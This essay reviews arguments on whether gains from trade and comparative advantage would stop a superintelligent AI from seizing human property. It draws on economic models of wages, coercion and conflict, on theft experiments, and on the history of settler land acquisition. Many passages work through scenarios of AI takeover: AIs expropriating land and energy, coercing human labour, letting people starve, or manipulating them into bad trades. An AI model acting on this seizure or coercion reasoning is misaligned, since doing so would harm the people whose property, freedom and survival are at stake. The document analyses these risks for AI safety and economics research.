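In *AGI will not make labor worthless*, Maxwell Tabarrok points out that less skilled workers already trade with many people who are better than them at every task, and that their incomes have risen. This comparison already includes secure ownership, because the law generally stops skilled workers from taking other people's homes and savings. In a later post, Tabarrok says explicitly that people will own the AIs.

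In May 2026, Econlib published an article with a similar example, in which a master weaver leaves the winding of bobbins to a slower apprentice. The article warns that we cannot infer from comparative advantage how the two sides will share the benefits, but it does not discuss whether ownership would be secure.

Clear cases of other writers extending these arguments to claims about safety are hard to find, although it would be easy to do. IC2 Institute's *Will AI Really Replace Our Jobs?* cites Smith to support a claim about jobs. David Oks has used comparative advantage to argue that AI will not cause mass job losses. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, from February 2026, disputes his claims about workers' prospects. Daigle also quotes Oks, in *Don't trust the robots, even if they won't steal your job*, a title that separates the question of trust from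 the question of jobs.

The title of economist Robert Murphy's 2023 podcast episode, *Why the SuperAIs Won't Steal Our Jobs or Slaughter Us, Part 2*, conflates the two comparisons. But according to the episode summary, Murphy uses comparative advantage only for the claim about jobs, then turns to the fear that AIs will use people's bodies as building material.

The nearest thing to a clear case of the confusion comes from a critic who wrote a rebuttal of the idea that comparative advantage makes advanced AI safe. The critic introduced the rebuttal with an online tool made by Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, in which ten people and ten AIs divide up work, to show that people would still have something useful to do. Krier acknowledged that this would not be enough for people to flourish, and the critic mentioned that Krier did not think comparative advantage would be enough on its own. Another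 writer, who also doubts that comparative advantage will protect workers, thought the critic was attacking a position that nobody held. The critic reported having seen people say exactly that, but gave no examples.

### Comparing trade with war or theft

The forum post *AGI & War* summarises and answers a different argument, which the economist Garett Jones made in a few tweets. Powerful countries today usually trade with far weaker ones instead of destroying them and taking what they have. Jones took this as evidence that superintelligence would not lead to disaster, because if trade is so valuable and war so costly, an even more powerful party should have the same reason to prefer trade.

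This argument correctly compares trade with expropriation. *AGI & War* calls it reasonable but says it depends on people being the most valuable thing in a country. The United States might be able to conquer Mexico, but it would struggle to control the population, and the fighting would destroy much of what Mexicans produce. Once AIs could do people's work cheaply, most of the value would lie in land, resources and machines, which are easier to steal. The conqueror could then kill the population and run copies of its own AIs in their place.

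Labour's share of income gives an idea of how much this would change. By Tabarrok's figures, workers have received 50–60% of total output for at least 200 years. A conqueror that took all of a country's land and machines but got no work from its people would gain at most about half of the country's income, and probably much less, because factories need workers. If the conqueror could replace every worker with an AI, it could gain almost all of that income.

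The reply shows that the prize from war would be larger, but not that war would be easier to win, since the defenders would have AIs too. Jones's argument could therefore still hold between countries with similar technology. It would be much weaker for people who face AIs and have no comparable AIs on their side. The example of Mexico shows that the danger could come from human governments as well as from misaligned AIs.

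Salib and Goldstein's argument belongs in this group too, because they compare trade with attack and defend the property rights their argument relies on. Thompson compares trade with theft. In his model, an AI wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. If people can punish theft, and are better off punishing it than tolerating it, the AI buys the zinc it needs.

Thompson then removes people's protections one at a time. An AI might be too strong to punish, but if people could move to another AI's territory, it would have reason to take only part of their zinc. Even if they were trapped, a patient AI would leave them enough to make further work worthwhile. Suppose it gets S in the first year and s in each later year if it steals everything, or T every year if it takes only part. It does at least as well by taking part when

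δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

where δ is how much a unit of zinc next year is worth to it compared with a unit now. If S is 100, s is 10 and T is 40, δ has to be at least two-thirds.

Thompson presents this as an optimistic result, but the AI in these two cases never pays for anything, because it always does better by taking part of the zinc than by buying it. Thompson treats slavery as an example of the same logic, since a patient owner would keep slaves fed and healthy. The argument supports the conclusion that humans would survive, but not that they would have secure property or freedom.

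One of the paper's footnotes also appeals to comparative advantage. Thompson says there that a superintelligence would want human output because its computing power would have better uses than making zinc. This gives the AI a reason to leave mining to people if the alternative is using its existing computers. But it might produce more by using people's land and energy to build new machines. If those machines could run the mine, s might be 60 instead of 10. Seizure would then bring in 100 in the first year and 60 a year afterwards, which is better than 40 a year however patient the AI is.

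In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People then produce just enough to live on until the AI pays them in advance, which it will do if it is patient enough. This reasoning relies on the AI being unable to steal zinc that does not exist yet, but the AI could steal the mine instead.

### Relying on property

Assadi's argument belongs here because it would hold even if people had nothing to sell. Barnett made clear in an online exchange that his view does not depend on people's labour either.

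A critic grouped Barnett with the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, saying they expected humans to remain dominant and AIs to respect the law, apparently because AIs would benefit from trade with people. Barnett objected that this described his view poorly. He expects people to become economically obsolete and to hold a shrinking share of wealth and power, unless they upgrade their minds. But he thinks this will happen peacefully and people will be able to retire in comfort.

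The critic asked whether "trade" then meant only that people would spend money. Barnett answered that people can trade anything they own, as retired people do with their savings. The critic apologised for misdescribing him. The original summary had turned a view about property into an argument from gains from trade, which is easier to refute. Barnett's reply still assumes that people's property would stay safe, which he defends elsewhere.

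### Where the mistake appears

The five critical texts mostly do not name the people they are answering. In *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2014), a survey of proposals for dealing with dangerous AI, Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy write that economic arguments are "sometimes invoked" to show that AIs would rather trade with people than harm them. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that these arguments assume AIs would lack the will or opportunity to eliminate people and replace them with better trading partners.

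They also describe a danger that neither comparison covers. An AI could respect people's property rights and still manipulate them into a series of bad trades that left them with almost nothing. Each trade would look voluntary, so a right to refuse would help only people who could recognise a bad deal.

Among the other critical texts, only *AGI & War* names someone whose argument for peaceful trade it disputes. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* responds to Yudkowsky's essay.

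The table lists all 14 texts, with the five critical ones at the end.

| Text | What it compares trade or peace with | Secure ownership | Subject of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI alignment through comparative advantage* | AIs doing everything themselves | Assumed | Survival |
| Smith | Unemployment | Assumed | Jobs |
| Tabarrok | Unemployment | Assumed | Jobs |
| Econlib | Unemployment | Unmentioned | Jobs |
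| Jones | War | Not assumed | Survival |
| Salib and Goldstein | Attack | Argued for | Survival |
| Thompson | Theft | Not assumed | Survival |
| Assadi | Expropriation | Argued for | Survival and property |
| Barnett's reply | Violent takeover | Assumed | Survival and prosperity |
| *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* | Seizure | Not assumed | Property |
| Sotala and Yampolskiy | Replacing people | Not assumed | Survival |
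| Yudkowsky | Seizure | Not assumed | Survival |
| *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* | Autarky and seizure | Not assumed | Survival and property |
| *AGI & War* | War | Not assumed | Survival |

Six of the nine favourable texts are about survival, and only one of those six, a forum post, rests on the comparison with autarky. Its author gave up part of the claim when challenged. Neither of the two academic papers among the nine confuses the two comparisons outright, although Thompson's footnote comes close. Jones's tweets also avoid the mistake, so a short or informal argument is not necessarily confused.

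In this sample, the plain mistake therefore appears more often in critics' descriptions of their opponents than in the opponents' own writing. The forum post and the comment about a clever AI are real examples, so critics did not invent it. But refuting the plain mistake does not refute the arguments of Jones, Thompson, Assadi, and Salib and Goldstein.

### Treating seizure as free and certain

Critics can make the reverse mistake by assuming that seizure costs nothing and cannot fail. Of the five critical texts, only *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives a probability of success. Yudkowsky gives no cost for taking Earth's sunlight, and *AGI & War* considers what a conqueror could take after winning, but not how likely it would be to win. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* also describes a superintelligence that can take whatever it wants, but states this as an assumption.

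An argument that is only about an AI people cannot harm can reasonably leave out what the AI would lose by attacking. Applying the conclusion to weaker systems is a mistake, because they might lose a great deal.

Even Armstrong understates what an AI could lose. He says that the longer the universe lasts, the worse the odds an AI would accept. Suppose, in his example, that the person receives a million joules every day, while the AI risks losing a single stock of a million joules. If the universe has one day left, the AI needs about a 50% chance of success to break even. With ten days left it needs about 9%, and with a thousand days left about 0.2%. The figure never falls below 0.1%, because the longer the universe lasts, the more future trade the AI would also lose by failing. If the AI instead risked losing a daily income of a million joules, the figure would stay at about 50%.

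Some economic models explicitly assume that an agent can seize resources without spending any. In Gans (2017), *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, a stronger agent can take everything that weaker agents own. An AI must spend resources to become stronger, but it can start by taking the weakest agent's resources, which requires no spending. Gans adds that philosophers usually say the AI gets its first resources by persuading people or trading services with them. If they are right, trade could give an AI the means to seize things later.

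According to Thompson, Gans nevertheless finds that the AI might hold back, because gathering resources would require it to create other AIs that it might be unable to control. So people do not necessarily lose everything, even in a model where the AI can seize some resources without any loss to itself.

In an online debate about trade with AIs, one commenter complained of often seeing the claim that a much stronger party will always destroy a weaker one. The commenter argued that people would gladly give mosquitoes stored blood in return for not biting anyone, and that this would be cheaper than wiping them out. The deal fails because mosquitoes cannot make agreements. Better technology would not necessarily favour extermination, because it might also make stored blood cheaper.

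Another commenter replied that killing people would be a one-off cost with lasting benefits for an AI. This is also the difficulty with Salib and Goldstein's model. The distinction between one-off and recurring costs matters for mosquitoes too. If wiping them out cost 100 and feeding them cost 5 a year, a person who discounted the future by 5% a year would find the two equally expensive. A more patient person would prefer extermination. Halving both costs would not change the choice.

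## Whether human work is worth more than the resources people use

Even if an AI could seize people's land and energy without effort or risk, it would lose by doing so if the seizure ended human work that was worth more to it than the land and energy. Comparative advantage implies only that both sides could do better by trading than by not trading, which can be true even when human work is worth almost nothing. It therefore can't establish that the work is worth more than the resources people use.

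### Three thresholds

Suppose a person's land yields 100 units of energy a day, and the person needs 10 of them to stay alive. An AI could turn each unit of energy into one unit of output. The AI would never pay more units for a day of the person's work than that work is worth to it.

If the work is worth 4 units, the person can earn something, but not enough to live on. Comparative advantage implies only that the person can earn something. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that the principle doesn't determine how much people earn or how many of them have jobs.

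If a person's work is worth 40 units, the person can earn more than the subsistence wage, which is the pay needed to stay alive. But the AI could still make 100 units from the land the person uses. The AI can lose by taking the land and going without the work only if the work is worth more than 100 units.

| Value of a day's work to the AI | Can the person earn a wage? | Can the person live on it? | Could the AI lose by taking the land and going without the work? |
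|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Yes | No | No |
| 40 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 140 | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it pays less than 40 |

The last row depends on the wage because the AI gains only what is left after paying it. Higher wages therefore reduce what the AI would lose by dispossessing people. If the AI pays 20 units for work worth 140, it gains 120 by trading, which is more than the land would yield. If it pays 60, it gains only 80 and would do better to take the land.

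### Smith's argument about computing power

Because an AI can copy itself, it is limited by the resources its copies need to run, not by time in the way a busy lawyer is. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Noah Smith argues that a limited supply of computing power could keep human work valuable no matter how capable AI becomes.

In his example, an AI doctor provides $1,000 of value in a one-hour appointment, while a human doctor provides $200. The computing power the AI uses for that appointment would produce $2,000 if the AI worked as an electrical engineer instead. Using it for medicine would give up $2,000 to gain $1,000, so it is better for the AI to do the engineering and the person to see the patient, even though the AI is five times better at medicine.

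Technologists often tell Smith that computing power will become too cheap for this to matter. He replies that a richer society would find ever more valuable uses for AI, so diverting it to a job that people could do would always mean giving up one of them. His argument requires a limit that applies to AI but not to people, such as the supply of computing power, which human brains and muscles don't use.

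The doctor can earn a wage and perhaps live on it, but whether the doctor's work is worth more than the resources that support it depends on what an AI could do with the doctor's food, home and electricity. If those resources could power another set of chips doing $2,000 of engineering an hour, they would be worth ten times as much to the AI as the doctor's work. The extra energy would be useless to the AI if it had no spare chips.

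A shortage of chips therefore protects people by making their work more valuable to an AI and their energy less valuable. It would not protect any chips they owned, because the AI would want those even more.

Smith accepts that energy could be a problem, because AI owners might bid up its price until other people could not afford food. He cites a famine in India in the late 1800s that killed millions, which cash-crop farming may have made worse. He expects most governments to prevent such an outcome, and in his 2026 repost he favours laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people need. This answer fits his assumption that people own the AIs, but it would not help against an AI that governments could not control.

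### Chips or energy

Salib and Goldstein derive a condition for peace from Smith's point. Human work can keep its value if workers do not use up the AI's bottleneck resource and the AI always has a valuable use for more of it. An AI short of chips could give people energy or vaccine formulas in exchange for maintenance, and would give up little by doing so.

An AI short of energy would do the maintenance itself, because it could do the job with less energy than a person would need. Salib and Goldstein expect such an AI to seize the world's power production and "let humans starve in the dark".

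A human body runs on about 100 watts. If an AI could do a person's job on 50 watts, hiring the person would save it only 50 watts, so it would never pay enough to keep the person alive. It would also gain more by taking the energy the person uses than by buying their work.

A rough calculation suggests how far away this might be. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ on 700 watts, so matching the lower estimate would take about 7,000 watts. The energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year, according to *AI energy use*, a tracker by the research group Epoch AI. At that rate, the power needed to match a brain would fall to 100 watts in about 13 years on the lower estimate and 26 on the higher one.

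The trend may not last that long. But an AI might not need to match a whole brain to do someone's job, and growing food takes much more energy than the food contains.

Salib and Goldstein reply that a powerful AI short of energy could help build fusion reactors, and that chips would then be its bottleneck. They expect more powerful AIs to face fewer shortages in general, and so fewer shortages that bring them into conflict with people. But a powerful AI could also build chip factories, which might make energy the bottleneck again.

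Smith doubts that turning energy into computing power will become easy. He cites Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a semiconductor factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have changed little while factory costs have risen, so something other than energy must be causing the increase. This is a good reason to expect chips to stay scarce for some time, but an AI might eventually supply much of the equipment and expertise that now limit production.

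### What limits AI in 2026

Recent evidence supports both sides. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page reports that AI chip production in 2025 depended mainly on two scarce inputs: advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip together, and high-bandwidth memory.

China has plentiful energy, but that is not enough to produce large amounts of AI computing power. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much of it as Nvidia this year. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to an estimate Epoch AI published in November 2026.

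Others think energy has become the main constraint. INFORMS's *Optimizing Data Centers in an Age of Power Constraints* (2026) describes it as the new limit on AI's growth now that manufacturers have increased chip production. A Stanford course page gives the same conclusion, based on growth rates of 45% a year for chip production and 15% for energy capacity.

The largest AI projects have secured power much faster than 15% a year, so those growth rates do not settle the question. According to Epoch AI, the power capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. Some outside forecasters cited in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, also by Epoch AI, expect OpenAI and Anthropic each to have 5–6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, around two and a half to three times as much as a year earlier.

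A shortage of electricity for data centres is also different from a shortage of the energy that keeps people alive. *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is partly about how quickly a large data centre can connect to the grid. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic each used 6 gigawatts, their total of 12 would be far below the 800 gigawatts that all human bodies run on.

For now, chips limit AI at least as clearly as energy does, and AI does not compete with people for food on any large scale. But these sources describe companies trying to expand over the next few years. An AI powerful enough to seize the world's resources might face different shortages.

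### Wages below subsistence

Several economic models examine what happens to wages once AI can do all human work. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) puts the chance of this happening at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100 years.

His argument relies on diminishing returns. AIs that can replace people in every job act like a huge increase in the number of workers. If something else that production needs does not increase as well, each worker adds less to output and earns less. Barnett uses a standard formula for output:

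Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ·Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

Here L is labour, including AIs; K is capital, such as factories; W is land; and A is the level of technology. If labour and capital both grow k-fold while land stays fixed, wages are multiplied by k⁻ᶜ.

Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1. A thousandfold increase in labour alone would cut wages by 94%. If capital also grew a thousandfold, wages would fall by half. Doubling the productivity of technology would then restore them to their original level.

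Barnett thinks technology may well keep wages up for years, but he argues that it cannot improve forever. Even 1% growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding more AIs would push wages down.

In an economy with only human workers, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers would starve and the survivors would earn more. If AIs could run on less energy than people need, wages could stay below human subsistence.

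By the same formula, when labour and capital grow a thousandfold, wages halve but the income from each acre rises about 500-fold, so an acre's income grows 1,000-fold relative to a wage. In Barnett's model, growth in the number of AIs would make people's work less likely to be worth more than their land, even if better technology kept wages high.

Barnett thinks people could still live well on investments, government support and charity. He accepts that they might lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, and might then be unable to support themselves by working.

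### Restrepo's ceiling on wages

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, is more optimistic about wages. He assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. AIs then do all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy, but may leave people some less essential work, such as hospitality and live performance.

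A worker in Restrepo's model can never earn more than the value of the computing power it would take to replace them. For example, if replacing someone took 3 units of computing power and each unit could earn $50 a day elsewhere, that person would earn at most $150 a day.

This ceiling limits Smith's argument. Smith says the value lost by diverting AI from its best use keeps rising "without limit" as AI produces more value. In Restrepo's basic model, however, the value of a unit of computing power settles at a constant level, and wages stop growing while output continues to rise. If AIs also do scientific research, wages grow as technology improves, but more slowly than output.

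Labour's share of income therefore shrinks towards zero. At the highest estimate for each brain, 8 billion people together perform fewer than 10²⁸ operations a second. Restrepo cites an estimate that computers could eventually perform 10⁵⁴, which would make the human contribution less than a trillionth of a trillionth of the total.

Even so, Restrepo finds that total wages would be higher than before AI, as long as computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. He reasons that workers could set up a zone without AI and earn what they earned before, so they would not accept less outside it. If they also needed scarce land or energy, they would have to compete with AIs for it. Restrepo answers that income from wages and land together would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". But an AI that seized the land would take the income from it.

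Restrepo also explains why people and AIs would not simply specialise in different work. If people did one essential kind of work and AIs did another, the supply of AI work would keep growing while the supply of human work stayed fixed, so output could keep growing only if AIs did both kinds.

In trade theory, a large country that makes both goods sets their relative price. If Freedonia in the first example were so large that it still had to make many of its own hotdogs, it would trade 2.25 buns for each Sylvanian hotdog, and the Sylvanians would get all the gains from trade.

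In Restrepo's model, the wage for work that both people and AIs do equals the value of the computing power that a worker saves, so AIs would lose nothing if they stopped hiring people. Even a high wage would then give AIs no reason to leave people their land.

In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast about Restrepo's chapter, Benzell and Fradkin suggest that one might read the chapter as a formal version of the claim that AIs would trade with people as people might trade with ants. The chapter supports the claim that people could find work, but not the claim that AIs would lose much without them.

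The change could also be sudden. If computing power is plentiful and AI lacks only certain skills, workers with those skills earn a premium until AI learns the last task they can do. Their wages then drop at once, and an AI's reason to keep them working could disappear just as quickly.

### Newer wage models

In three models from 2026, the results depend heavily on what AI still needs from people. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), companies need human labour to produce AI, so workers replaced by AI move into building it. This supports their wages, but would stop doing so if AIs could build more AIs without them.

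*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) uses a number, σ, to measure how easily AI can replace labour. More AI lowers labour's share of income if σ is above 1, but still raises wages if σ is below 1/α, where α is the share of income that goes to physical capital. If α is one-third, wages rise as long as σ is below 3. If AI were a perfect substitute for people, σ would be infinite and wages would fall.

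*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers AIs that keep their own earnings. People and AIs then both build up capital, and the human share of the economy gradually vanishes. In the paper, this outcome depends on AIs respecting people's property. People in this model could keep working with their own machines even if AIs had no use for their labour, but only while they still owned the machines.

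### What happened to horses

Horses are a common example of workers whose labour became worth less than the cost of keeping them. According to Our World in Data, the number of horses has fallen by about 40% worldwide since 1890, and by about 90% in Europe. These figures include horses that people keep for pleasure, so the number of working horses has probably fallen further.

Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things after cars arrived. Smith argues that they were replaced because they took up urban land and human time that had become more valuable in other uses. Food mattered less as a cause, since it became cheaper over the same period.

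People may not be safe even if chips are the bottleneck. Cars didn't eat oats, but horses still lost out to them because both needed space in cities. People might similarly lose land to AIs, even if the AIs had all the energy they needed.

The comparison with horses fails because horses had owners, who had a financial reason to keep them only while their work was worth more than their food and stabling. A person with land or savings can live without a wage, as long as nobody takes that property. People can also learn new jobs and pass laws to protect themselves. The decline of horses shows how work can lose its value, but because horses owned nothing, it doesn't show whether a stronger party would trade with a property owner or rob one.

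### Whether an AI could seize the work too

The comparison so far has assumed that taking people's land would end their work. In *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, Sherrinford points out that a conqueror sometimes takes both land and labour.

Suppose again that a person's willing work is worth 140 units a day and the AI pays 20 for it, gaining 120. If the AI instead takes the land, it gets 100 units, then spends 10 on keeping the person alive and 5 on guards, which leaves 85. Forced work worth 35 units would bring the total to 120, so coercion is better for the AI unless it destroys at least three-quarters of the work's value.

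People would be better protected if their work were worth much more. If willing work were worth 1,000 units, the AI would gain 980 from trade, and coercion would be worse for it if coercion destroyed more than about a tenth of the work's value. People's protection therefore depends on both how much their work is worth and how badly they would do it under threat.

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) examines when employers use force. In its model, an employer decides how much to spend on "guns", meaning anything that makes refusing a job worse, such as guards, confiscated identity papers or courts that favor the employer. At the same time, the employer offers a contract with a reward for success and a punishment for failure. The worker can then accept the contract or try to escape.

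An employer who wants more effort has to reward success, and a worker who has more to fear from refusing will accept a smaller reward. Force saves the employer more money when the worker succeeds more often, so effort and coercion rise together. The employer adds guns until

χ′(g) = a/η

where g is the number of guns, a is the worker's chance of success, η measures how expensive force is and χ′(g) is how steeply its cost is rising. If the cost rises with the square of g, an employer uses twice as much force on a worker who succeeds 80% of the time as on one who succeeds 40% of the time.

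Employers in this model use more force when the worker's output is more valuable. They use less when force is more expensive or workers have a better alternative if they refuse the job. Coercion always leaves the two sides worse off in total, but an employer who gains from it still has a reason to use it.

These results weaken the argument that valuable work would protect people. The more their work was worth to an AI, the more it could gain by forcing them to do it. Good pay also wouldn't show that people were free, since Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite evidence that coerced workers often receive nearly as much as comparable free ones.

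Land can be one of the better outside options, because people who can feed themselves can turn down bad jobs, and this gives employers a further reason to take it. Dippel, Greif and Trefler, in *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*, model plantation owners who lobby the government to evict and jail small farmers, so that people have fewer alternatives to plantation work. They study 14 sugar islands in the British West Indies from emancipation in 1838 to 1913. An AI might likewise gain more from seizing land than the land could produce, because the former owners would then work for less.

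Scarce labour does not reliably protect workers either. After the Black Death of 1346–53, serfdom became harsher in eastern Europe and declined in the west. *Contagious Coercion* (2023) describes how Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model can explain both outcomes. Scarcity makes each worker more valuable to a landlord, which encourages force, but it can reduce coercion where towns offer serfs a good alternative.

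Competing AIs might do as those towns did and offer better terms to people who escaped. But AIs could also buy the same work from one another, which would limit what they offered people.

### Work that is hard to compel

The main reply is that force works badly for skilled work. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that coerced workers have little reason to learn skills useful only to their current employer, because becoming more productive there brings more coercion. They would rather learn skills that help them elsewhere. This may explain why coercion is common in low-skilled work that depends on effort and rarer in work that requires care or skills specific to one employer.

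Blattman (2010), in *The economics of child soldiering*, describes a similar pattern in rebel groups, based on research with Bernd Beber. In their theory, able people have good alternatives and run away if a group tries to coerce them, so threats work only on the less able.

Part of this reply depends on workers being able to escape to another place. If one AI controlled everything, or several AIs agreed to return each other's escaped workers, skilled people would have no better alternative than anyone else. An AI could also train workers itself instead of waiting for them to choose to learn.

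Knowledge-based work also gives people some protection from expropriation, because a researcher can keep a good idea secret and an employer may never know. But an AI that was better than people at research would need their ideas less, so this protects people only while they know or notice things that the AI does not.

Careful manual work, such as maintaining an AI's computers, may be a better example. Salib and Goldstein suggest that human hands might remain better than robots at some delicate tasks for longer than expected. A resentful technician could ruin equipment worth far more than a day's wages. The AI could watch its technicians more closely, but using other AIs to do this would use up some of the computing power it had hired people to save.

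## When parties able to seize have traded instead

A stronger party's choice between trading and taking depends on more than how useful the weaker party is. Economists have studied this choice with models in which taking is an option and with experiments in which volunteers can rob one another. Writers on both sides of the AI debate also cite history, especially the European settlement of North America.

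### Models in which parties can take

In *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (2007), Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein describe a society without property, where anyone can take goods from anyone weaker without losing anything in the process. The strongest person takes whatever they want, the next strongest chooses from what remains, and so on down to the weakest. People then stop taking from each other, because nobody wants anything that a weaker person still has.

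This peace depends on appetites having limits. If the strongest person can use only 40 of 100 loaves and the second only 30, the third can have the remaining 30, but if the strongest can use all 100, everyone else goes hungry. Yudkowsky expects an AI to always want more energy, and such an AI would leave nothing. The goods in this model also exist from the start, so robbery does not reduce production.

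In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights* (1992), Stergios Skaperdas models two parties who each divide their effort between productive work and arms. Their work creates a joint output, and their arms determine how they split it. No law enforces the split, and the parties meet only once, so neither has a reputation to protect.

Suppose that output is 100 when neither side arms, and that they share it equally. A party that moves 1% of its effort into arms gets a larger share of a smaller output. Let c be the percentage by which output falls, and let k measure how effective arms are. In a standard version of the model, the party's share grows by k/2 percent, so arming does not pay when

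k/2 ≤ c

If both parties' work matters equally, c is 0.5 for each, and they stay at peace as long as k is no more than 1. With k at 0.8, a party that moved 1% of its effort into arms would raise its share from 50% to 50.2% but cut total output from 100 to 99.5, leaving it with slightly less than before. With k at 2, its share would rise to 50.5%, and it would end up with more. The other party would have the same incentive, and each would end up putting half its effort into arms.

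The table shows four cases for an AI and a group of people. In the last two, people contribute little, so c is 0.1 for them and 0.9 for the AI.

| | AI's effort on arms | People's effort on arms | Output | AI gets | People get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal contributions, k = 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Equal contributions, k = 2 | 50% | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| People contribute little, k = 1 | 0% | 70% | 88.7 | 29.5 | 59.2 |
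| The same, but k = 10 for the AI | 28% | 89% | 59.7 | 52.2 | 7.5 |

In the third case, people get twice as much as the AI. Skaperdas found that the less productive party can dominate the more productive one, because it gives up less by arming. This would favor people if their arms were as effective as an AI's, but if the AI's arms are ten times as effective, people get about an eighth of a much smaller output.

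So in the model, the two sides keep the peace without law when arms have little effect and both sides' work matters a good deal. The model also assumes that the AI needs people, since output in all four cases would be zero if people stopped working. An AI that could produce everything alone could also choose to get rid of them.

Herschel Grossman and Minseong Kim described another route to peace in *Swords or Plowshares?* (1995), where each side can build fortifications as well as weapons. If defence is effective enough compared with attack, each side builds enough fortifications that weapons aren't worth building for the other. Property is then secure, though both sides have to keep devoting resources to defence.

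### Experiments in which people can steal

Yvonne Durham, Jack Hirshleifer and Vernon Smith tested a similar model in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (1998). Pairs of players with unequal resources chose how much to put into joint production and how much into fighting over the product.

Suppose one player starts with 32 tokens and the other with 8. If each player's share is proportional to what they spend on fighting, the model predicts that they finish with about 12 and 10. The poorer player narrows the gap by spending everything on the fight. If shares depend on the fourth power of that spending, so that a small lead counts for much more, the model predicts about 17 and 3.

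The experiments broadly supported the model. Poorer players gained ground on richer ones when fighting was less decisive and lost ground when it was more decisive. Weapons that turn a modest advantage into near-certain victory are therefore the most dangerous to a weaker side.

Players in that experiment could not agree to respect each other's property. In another, participants could produce goods, specialise, exchange what they made, or take other people's goods at no cost. Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson (2010) report in *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property* that some groups established property without outside enforcement. These groups organised themselves, saw the gains from trade, persuaded their members that everyone would benefit if theft stopped, and acted on it. When the researchers offered optional private protection, outcomes were worse on average.

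Conversation seems to have encouraged fair play. Chapman University's *Steal or trade?* (2010) describes a public demonstration of the experiment, during which a screen showed the players' chat room. Students joked, pleaded and told each other off until people played fair.

In five of six sessions described in *Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade*, participants developed a custom that the researchers had not expected. They used the ability to steal as a way of trading, a practice called "mutual taking", and exchange then crowded out theft. Simulations with simple software agents had matched human behavior when property was secure, but they did not predict this custom. The agents adopted it once the researchers made it available to them.

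In *Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange*, Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues (2018) let participants give resources away, try to take them, or resist a theft at a loss to both sides. Many began by taking, then shifted over time to giving and returning favours, although nothing in the instructions suggested it. Participants ran short at different times, so someone with plenty had reason to help others who might later be able to return the favour. An AI would have this reason only if it expected to need help from people.

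In *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange*, Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson placed participants in three separate villages that needed one another to import a good available only from abroad. Groups with a history of unenforced property rights were worse at building the relationships this trade required. This gives some support to Assadi's advice to bring AIs into the property system early, before anyone has had a chance to steal.

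These results give more reason to expect peaceful trade between equals than between a strong party and a weak one. A thief in these experiments could take what a victim had made but could not kill the victim, take their place and produce the goods alone. Participants also shared a language and a culture in which most people already thought stealing was wrong.

### Raid or trade

In 1994, the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney published the best-known attempt to explain when white Americans bought Native American land and when they fought for it. According to Truth on the Market's *Raid or Trade?*, a summary of their article, relations began fairly peacefully and worsened over time. Native nations sometimes gave up their claims when settlers arrived, and when they pressed those claims, the two sides usually negotiated at first.

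Anderson and McChesney asked why two sides that would both prefer a settlement fought so often, a question that also motivates the bargaining model of war. Their answer depends on the costs of each option. If landowners would sell to settlers for 30, negotiating costs another 10 and fighting would cost 60, the settlers save 20 by buying.

Two changes could reverse this. First, buying could become harder. The nations of the Great Plains followed the bison herds, and The American Conservative explains that their claims to particular land were less clear and harder to enforce. If working out who can sell the land raises the cost of negotiating from 10 to 40, buying costs 70 and fighting is cheaper.

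The other change is that somebody else pays for the fighting. If an army does the fighting and taxpayers cover 50 of the 60, the settlers pay only 10 and now prefer war, even though the country as a whole spends 60 to save 40. Before the United States had a large standing army, settlers usually had to fight for land themselves or rely on local militias.

A standing army also employed people who gained from war. Birzer (2017), in *Terry Anderson’s SOVEREIGN NATIONS OR RESERVATIONS (1995)*, quotes Anderson's point that fighting advanced the careers of full-time officers and increased the budgets of the bureaucrats behind them. In 1866 General Sherman complained that he did not see how the army could "make a decent excuse for an Indian war".

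The counts of treaties and battles fit this account. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports that treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840, but battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. The comparison ends there because Congress stopped making treaties with Native nations in 1871.

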